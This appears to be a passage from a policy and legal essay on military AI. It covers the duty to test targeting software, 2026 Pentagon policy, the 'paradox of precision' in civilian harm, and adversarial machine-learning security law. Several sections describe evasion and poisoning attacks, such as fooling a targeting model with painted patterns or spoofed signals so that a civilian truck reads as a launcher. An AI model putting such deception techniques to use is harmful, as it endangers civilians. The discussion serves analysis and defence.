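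Restraint may also help a less careful rival. A government that spends two years testing may face an enemy that spent two months, and information about safety could make the enemy's weapons more reliable. The authors acknowledge this problem and say that a state must weigh the danger of a more capable adversary against the danger of one with unsafe weapons. They add that the state also has a duty to protect its own population. No formula settles the balance, they say, but they ask states to attempt it in good faith. Gradual fielding eases the tension somewhat, because soldiers get the functions that have passed their tests while work continues on the rest. It helps little if the function needed to win a battle is still untested.

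Their reply on verification is weaker. They suggest that inspectors could observe how a system behaves without seeing its code. But they also say that a weapon's own developers struggle to generalise from tests, because the range of possible situations is immense. A foreign inspector watching a demonstration arranged by the host would learn even less, and the host could change the software the next day. Observation could show that a system can recognise a white flag, for example, but not that it will do so in a war.

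They call for "rigorous" testing but never say how much is enough. They accept that some risk of failure will remain and want systems to fail "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. Somebody must first decide what error rate is acceptable when an error may kill a civilian. Testers can then use statistics to work out how many trials they need. If a model makes no mistakes in a set of independent trials, they need about 3,000 trials to be 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in a thousand, and about 30,000 for one in ten thousand. They would have to repeat the trials for a new environment, such as the desert.

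The authors advise comparing a system with its alternatives, which suggests a possible standard of fielding the software only where it makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people or machines it would replace. They do not adopt this as a rule, and it would require militaries to measure their own soldiers' errors. A good score might also be misleading. Buchan warns that a system's compliance "may be more luck than judgement" without an explanation of why it distinguishes civilians from combatants correctly.

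### From a moral duty to a legal one

Asaf Lubin, who teaches law at Indiana University, wants to give the principle of just preparation for war legal force, since moral principles alone do not bind procurement offices. His *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) cites Regan and Davidovic among the writers who developed the idea. He argues that developers can build future violations of the law of war into software in peacetime, when most of that law does not yet apply.

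Lubin gives the hypothetical example of a drone fleet called Emberstrike. Its engineers train it on battles in open countryside, and an army then uses it in a crowded city. The fleet flags people repairing rooftop antennas as threats and produces so many alerts that commanders approve strikes without proper checks. Lubin asks whether the law should already apply when the engineers make their choices, before anyone has died.

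He finds Article 36 too weak to do this alone. The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not joined the protocol that contains it, and few of the states that have joined acknowledge carrying out reviews. Buchan says fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. Lubin suggests a new treaty where a technology changes warfare fundamentally, as military AI may. More often, he thinks, lawyers could use *jus ante bellum* to interpret existing rules so that they extend further into peacetime. He does not choose between these routes, and his proposal is so far more a research programme than a draft law.

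Lubin also reports the philosopher Roger Wertheimer's complaint that writers on *jus ante bellum* began with policies they wanted to promote and then presented them as principles of just war. The complaint has some force against the testing duty, because Human Rights Watch derives much the same requirement from existing law, reasoning that attackers must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do and so need to test it. *Jus ante bellum* adds more to Regan's half of the argument. The rules on fighting a war do not cover how a government talks about its weapons in peacetime, and Lubin considers the UN Charter's ban on threats of force too undeveloped to govern most preparations.

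### Practice in 2026

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch finds that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. The group was arguing for a moratorium and does not measure the gap between adoption and testing, but one of its examples shows how quickly a system can reach the field. Britain awarded contracts for ASGARD, a digital targeting system, in January 2025 and had a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. An exercise is a reasonable place to try a prototype, and Davidovic and Regan recommend tests with real users. An army would breach the first duty they describe if it took such a system to war on the evidence of an exercise alone.

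Human Rights Watch also insists that an army must know how a system behaves before fielding it, and that improving the system by trial and error on real people is no substitute. Gradual fielding can meet this demand if the untested functions run only in shadow mode, but not if the army first tries them on a few real targets.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that senior officials must approve the systems the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". As written, the review resembles the authors' first duty, but it is hard to know how much effect it has had. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a defence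 news site, in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision on the notification of waivers that Congress has since passed.

The United States also reviews the legality of new weapons, though Buchan notes that it does so as a matter of policy and does not accept Article 36 as binding customary law. Its reviews cover weapons and weapon systems but not other "means" of warfare. Software that only recommends targets could therefore go unreviewed unless officials treat it as an integral part of a weapon. Regan and Davidovic would count such software as part of an AI-enabled weapon.

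On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum on revising the directive. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, it allowed 90 days for a revision that would "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. A revision could cut paperwork and keep every test, so the order alone does not violate the testing duty. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions, on which there is still no agreement. That counts against Regan's hope that rival states will come to share them.

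The Pentagon also requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article also reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

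American policy has moved further from Regan's duty than from Davidovic's. In 2023 Regan and Davidovic praised the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a signal to other states that it would field AI systems only after careful review. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is titled *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, which is close to the language they advise against. Buchan quotes similar language from Vladimir Putin, who said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

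In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. He named the project to create it after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Brandi Vincent (2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. The deadlines she lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing. However, a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters may not be where testing rules belong. A rival's planners will see the deadline and the speeches but will have to guess what testing the systems undergo.

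## Legal risks under the law of war and under cybersecurity law

A commander must make a legal decision each time she uses a weapon, even a well-tested one. According to TalksOnLaw, Regan said in the 2024 interview that explainability matters legally because a commander must be able to justify a strike. The legal standard is that of a reasonable commander, an experienced officer who acts in good faith on the information available at the time. To apply that standard, an investigator has to know her reasons.

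Suppose the truck software reports a 92% chance that a truck is carrying ammunition. If the screen also shows two trips to an artillery battery and an intercepted radio call, the officer can weigh those facts and an investigator can check them later. If it shows only the score, her reason for attacking is that a program produced a high number. The strike could still be lawful. Armies have always relied on sources they could not fully explain, such as an informant with a good record. Strong test results in similar conditions would give her some grounds for trusting the score, though they would not show whether this particular truck is carrying ammunition.

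Regan argues in *International Law and the Humanization of Warfare* (2023) that judges have to defer much more to military judgment in war than to police judgment in peacetime, because ordinary experience is a poor guide to what an attack will gain. The essay does not discuss AI, but the case for deference assumes that a trained officer exercised judgment. It is much weaker if the officer approved an AI system's score that she could not examine. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

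The handout *Autonomous Weapons* also attributes to Regan the view that AI systems cannot assess context or interpret human intent. Both abilities matter to the rule of distinction. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe, and only the first makes him a lawful target. The claim is out of date as a general statement about AI, since current models can describe a scene and make sensible guesses about what people in it are doing. The footage often limits the assessment more than the model does. If it does not show why the man is digging, neither a better model nor a human analyst can recover the reason from it, though the analyst can ask a patrol to look or wait until morning. In cases of doubt, the law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, so the officer needs to know when the software's output is a guess.

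### The paradox of precision

TalksOnLaw paraphrases Regan's phrase "paradox of precision" in two ways. In the interview summary, each weapon is accurate, but civilians suffer mainly from the gradual loss of housing, medical care and basic utilities as the campaign goes on. In the handout, confidence in AI's accuracy leads to more strikes and therefore more total harm. The two versions are compatible, since the first describes how damage accumulates and the second explains why the number of strikes grows. But Regan was previewing unfinished work, and the paraphrases do not show which mechanism he thinks matters more.

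The handout's version is easy to show with invented numbers:

| Hypothetical campaign | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| With AI | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |

Each strike in the second campaign kills 60% fewer civilians, but the campaign as a whole kills twice as many. At 0.8 deaths per strike, the total stays below the original 200 only if the army carries out fewer than 250 strikes.

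The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so no officer ever has to weigh the total of 400 deaths. Every strike in the second campaign would satisfy the rule more easily than a strike on the same target in the first.

The second campaign's higher total alone does not prove that it is worse, because the army has also hit five times as many targets, with fewer deaths per target. Regan's worry is strongest if each additional target brings less benefit. An army will presumably choose the most important targets first, so one that can strike 500 targets instead of 100 will also hit more minor ones. Harm can also grow faster than the number of strikes. A hospital with three power lines may keep running after it loses two, but the strike that cuts the third shuts down its operating theatres. If three officers approve those strikes in different weeks, each may record only one damaged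 line.

The third officer could count the hospital's closure as expected harm if she knew about the earlier strikes, but an officer in her position often lacks that information. Participants in an October 2025 Georgetown Law workshop, part of the project on cumulative harm, discussed how planners have traditionally counted deaths, injuries and direct property damage but overlooked the wider effects on civilian life. They examined Gaza, Aleppo and Mosul, where damage to infrastructure had long-term humanitarian consequences, and found serious gaps in the data that commanders would need. Software that maps how a city's water, power and health systems depend on one another could help fill those gaps, so AI might reduce the harm Regan describes as well as add to it.

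Regan's 2023 essay helps explain why the law has this gap. He calls IHL "starkly consequentialist" because it permits an attacker to kill civilians foreseeably, though not intentionally, as long as the number is not excessive. Part of the rationale is that force will save lives by ending the war sooner. That rationale concerns the whole war, but the proportionality test applies to each attack separately. The researchers on the cumulative harm project want to add a test of "strategic proportionality", under which a state at war would also have to balance the total civilian harm against clearly defined strategic aims. Such a test would be hard to apply, because nobody knows halfway through a war how many deaths the remaining strikes will cause or how much sooner they will end it.

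Human rights law would be stricter, since it generally allows a state to kill only to stop a grave threat to life. Regan argues against using it alone to regulate intense fighting. His example is *Kerimova v. Russia*, about air attacks that killed 14 residents of a Chechen town held by rebels. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia had no choice but to bomb, but found a violation because Russia had neither warned the residents nor tried to evacuate them. Regan thinks courts risk weakening human rights law in peacetime if they stretch it to fit a battle. He wants them to recognise the battle as an armed conflict and apply IHL alongside human rights law. His answer to cumulative harm therefore has to come largely from changes to IHL or from policy.

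Policy can change faster than law. Regan, who moderated a Carnegie Council panel on the essay, pointed to a Pentagon plan that aimed to reduce civilian harm as much as possible, beyond what the "not excessive" test requires. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, replied that an administration can reverse such policies more or less at will, and that they do not bind other states.

### The case that AI will spare civilians

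Defenders of precision can reply that the harm described in the paradox comes from a decision to fight harder, not from the tool. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to reduce civilian casualties, while others insist that it cannot replace professional judgment. Better data could show an officer that a warehouse has become a shelter, or that a street empties at noon. Regan's own ethics centre at Georgetown helped convene a conference on "precision lethality", which CERL's *The Conference* defines as neutralising an adversary with high accuracy and minimal collateral damage. Its organisers hold that operations with few civilian casualties are also more effective. The drone figures that Regan cited in 2023 give defenders of precision some support, since the civilian share of the dead fell sharply after 2012.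 However, total civilian deaths can still rise while that share falls if the number of strikes grows fast enough.

The pace of target selection has grown. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, Brianna Rosen cites a former head of the Israeli military as saying that AI-assisted target generation rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that the military acted on half of them. She adds that nobody outside knows how much of the later death toll in Gaza is due to AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett report that US Central Command claimed to generate 1,000 targets an hour in the 2026 war with Iran, and that about 1,700 civilians reportedly died. They conclude that AI produces more targets but does not necessarily make targeting more accurate. Their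 figures are consistent with Regan's paradox but do not prove it, because they do not show how many civilians would have died in a campaign without AI. Dorsey and Moffett also suggest that incomplete, biased or outdated data may have contributed to the strike on a girls' school at Minab. If so, an accurate missile could not have prevented the mistake, because the target itself was wrong.

### Deceiving a targeting model

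An enemy can also cause such errors on purpose. Regan warned in the interview that adversaries can spoof a targeting model by giving it misleading signals, so that it misreads what is there. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and the law allows most of them, but now the deception may have to fool only the software. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues found in 2018 that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a vehicle's vision system read it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would still have seen a stop sign.

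An army could use a similar trick to hide its ammunition trucks. It could also try to make a bakery's truck resemble a missile launcher, so that its opponent kills civilians and takes the blame. Ordinary tests give little protection against such tricks. Three thousand successful trials help estimate the error rate on trucks like those tested, but an enemy looks for a pattern that the testers never tried.

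The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends using different and independent sources of data, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. The truck software does not do this, because its second program relies on the first one's label. If an officer knows that the label can be faked and has time to check the original video but does not, she would find it hard to claim that she took all feasible precautions.

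Civilian companies' spam filters, face recognition systems and self-driving cars have the same weakness. Adversarial machine learning, the study of these attacks and of defences against them, is the subject of the 2023 report that Regan signed with 16 others.

### The 2023 report on AI vulnerabilities

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a technology policy programme at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center organised the July 2022 workshop that led to the report. The participants included security staff from industry, academics who study attacks on AI, lawyers who specialise in computer crime and AI liability, and government officials who oversee AI. People from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind and the Pentagon's AI office helped write the report.

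Regan is listed last and is not one of the five authors marked as organisers. The recommendations are those that most participants endorsed, and no passage is credited to him. His co-authorship is good evidence that he takes AI security seriously, but weak evidence of his views on specific questions such as the reach of anti-hacking law. The report's examples of "high-risk" AI are systems that affect housing, credit, jobs and healthcare. It is not about weapons, so applying it to targeting software is an inference.

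Musser and colleagues explain that engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software with a patch, a small change to the code. A flaw in a machine learning model comes from the interaction of its training data with the training method, so there may be no line of code to correct. Engineers may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, can make it worse at its normal work and may not remove the flaw. The flaw may also exist in only some versions of the model, so a defence that works on one drone could fail on another whose software the army has adjusted for the desert.

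People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses may defeat a face recognition system without meaning to attack it. For these reasons, the authors expect organisations to keep using models with known weaknesses and to limit the damage instead of removing the cause. That may be acceptable for an online shop, but in a targeting system the remaining risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

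The authors knew they had little evidence of real attacks. In September 2022 they found only one entry on a machine learning model in the main US database of software vulnerabilities, and it concerned an email filter. Most known attacks came from laboratory research. The authors suspected that victims were failing to notice attacks or keeping quiet about them. That is plausible, but it means the threat they described was partly a forecast.

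Their first group of recommendations is to use existing security processes. Organisations should manage AI security risks throughout a system's life. They should also try to fit AI flaws into the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the standard severity scores and the usual disclosure procedure, in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw and keeps it secret until a patch is ready. Workshop participants disagreed about flaws that have no patch. One thought they called for more secrecy, while another thought they called for less, because users need to protect themselves. Both concerns apply to an army, which must hide a weakness from the enemy but needs its own operators and allies to know about it.

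The second group concerns openness within and between organisations. Companies that saw attacks on their models had no trusted place to report them, so the authors ask for regular exchanges of information. They also want developers to think about security from the start, because some early choices are hard to undo. For example, many software libraries shrink images by a fast method that attackers can exploit, and a model trained on those images may need substantial retraining before it works with a safer method. People should also know when a high-risk AI system is making decisions about them. Most participants did not ask for every flaw to be made public.

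The recommendations on government support address an incentive problem. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes "two lines of code", while adding defences can take hundreds. The authors therefore want public money for AI security research and free defensive tools. They also want governments to provide test beds and audits as well as write standards, modelled on the US government's voluntary tests of face recognition software. Test beds and audits would suit Regan and Davidovic's testing duty well, because an outside team that tries to fool a weapon's software will find faults that a friendly demonstration would miss.

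### Anti-hacking law, liability and regulators

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. It prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A separate provision prohibits knowingly sending code or commands that damage a protected computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

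Attacks on AI do not fit this law well. Someone who puts tape on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car does not access the car's computer, and someone who sends misleading questions to a public chatbot is using access that its owner gave to everyone. The damage provision might still apply in some of these cases, but the authors consider the question unsettled.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had accepted money to search a licence plate database. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Researchers therefore do not commit a crime under the access provision merely by breaking a website's rules on how to use information they are allowed to see. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy, as opposed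 to a technical barrier, can determine which parts of a system are off limits.

Good-faith security researchers therefore still run some risk. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases against them, but a later administration could withdraw that policy, and it does not stop a company from suing. Researchers are safest working under a disclosure programme in which a system's owner invites outsiders to look for flaws.

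Musser and colleagues advise against a new law on "AI hacking", because a broad one might criminalize the researchers who find the flaws and existing offences already cover many harmful attacks. A person who causes a crash by altering a road sign could be charged with an offence such as endangerment, and one who steals money by fooling a model could be charged with wire fraud. The advice is sensible for civilian life, but anti-hacking law offers almost no protection in war, because the threat of prosecution won't deter an enemy who paints a pattern on a truck to fool a model. The law matters more to independent researchers, who might have warned the army about the flaw beforehand but could risk prosecution for finding it.

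Liability puts little pressure on developers to make AI products secure. Negligence, product liability and contract law all apply to these products, but US courts have rarely ruled on who must pay for poor security. It may be unclear whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care, contracts often disclaim warranties, and negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. In federal court, claimants must also show an injury that gives them the right to sue.

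Weapons suppliers have a further defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a supplier a reason to report a known weakness in a targeting model, but not to look for unknown ones.

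The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power over unfair and deceptive business practices against companies that failed to protect customers' data. The authors think it could use the same power against a company that sells an AI system with foreseeable weaknesses or exaggerates how robust the system is. They note that a 2022 Supreme Court decision limiting agencies' power over major economic questions casts doubt on the FTC's authority to do this. They ask each agency with powers over cybersecurity to state how those powers apply to AI and to set minimum standards. They did not yet support comprehensive legislation on liability, because too little was known about what it should require.

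### Developments since 2023

Several later measures match the recommendations. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to limit them. In its terms, a pattern that fools the truck software in the field is an evasion attack, and tampering with the footage used to train it is a poisoning attack. Shared terms address a complaint in the 2023 report that machine learning engineers and security specialists often lacked a common vocabulary. But NIST had already issued a draft taxonomy in 2019, so the workshop deserves little credit for this measure.

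In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation where one of the 17 authors worked, set up a channel for companies to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. The channel is close to the trusted forum the authors wanted, but its value depends on whether companies report attacks that embarrass them.

Legislators have gone further than the workshop did. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against poisoned data and deceptive inputs, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security and a framework of security requirements for its AI contractors. Those requirements could affect targeting software more directly than the FTC would. They do not amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so outside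 researchers should still get permission before probing a contractor's model.
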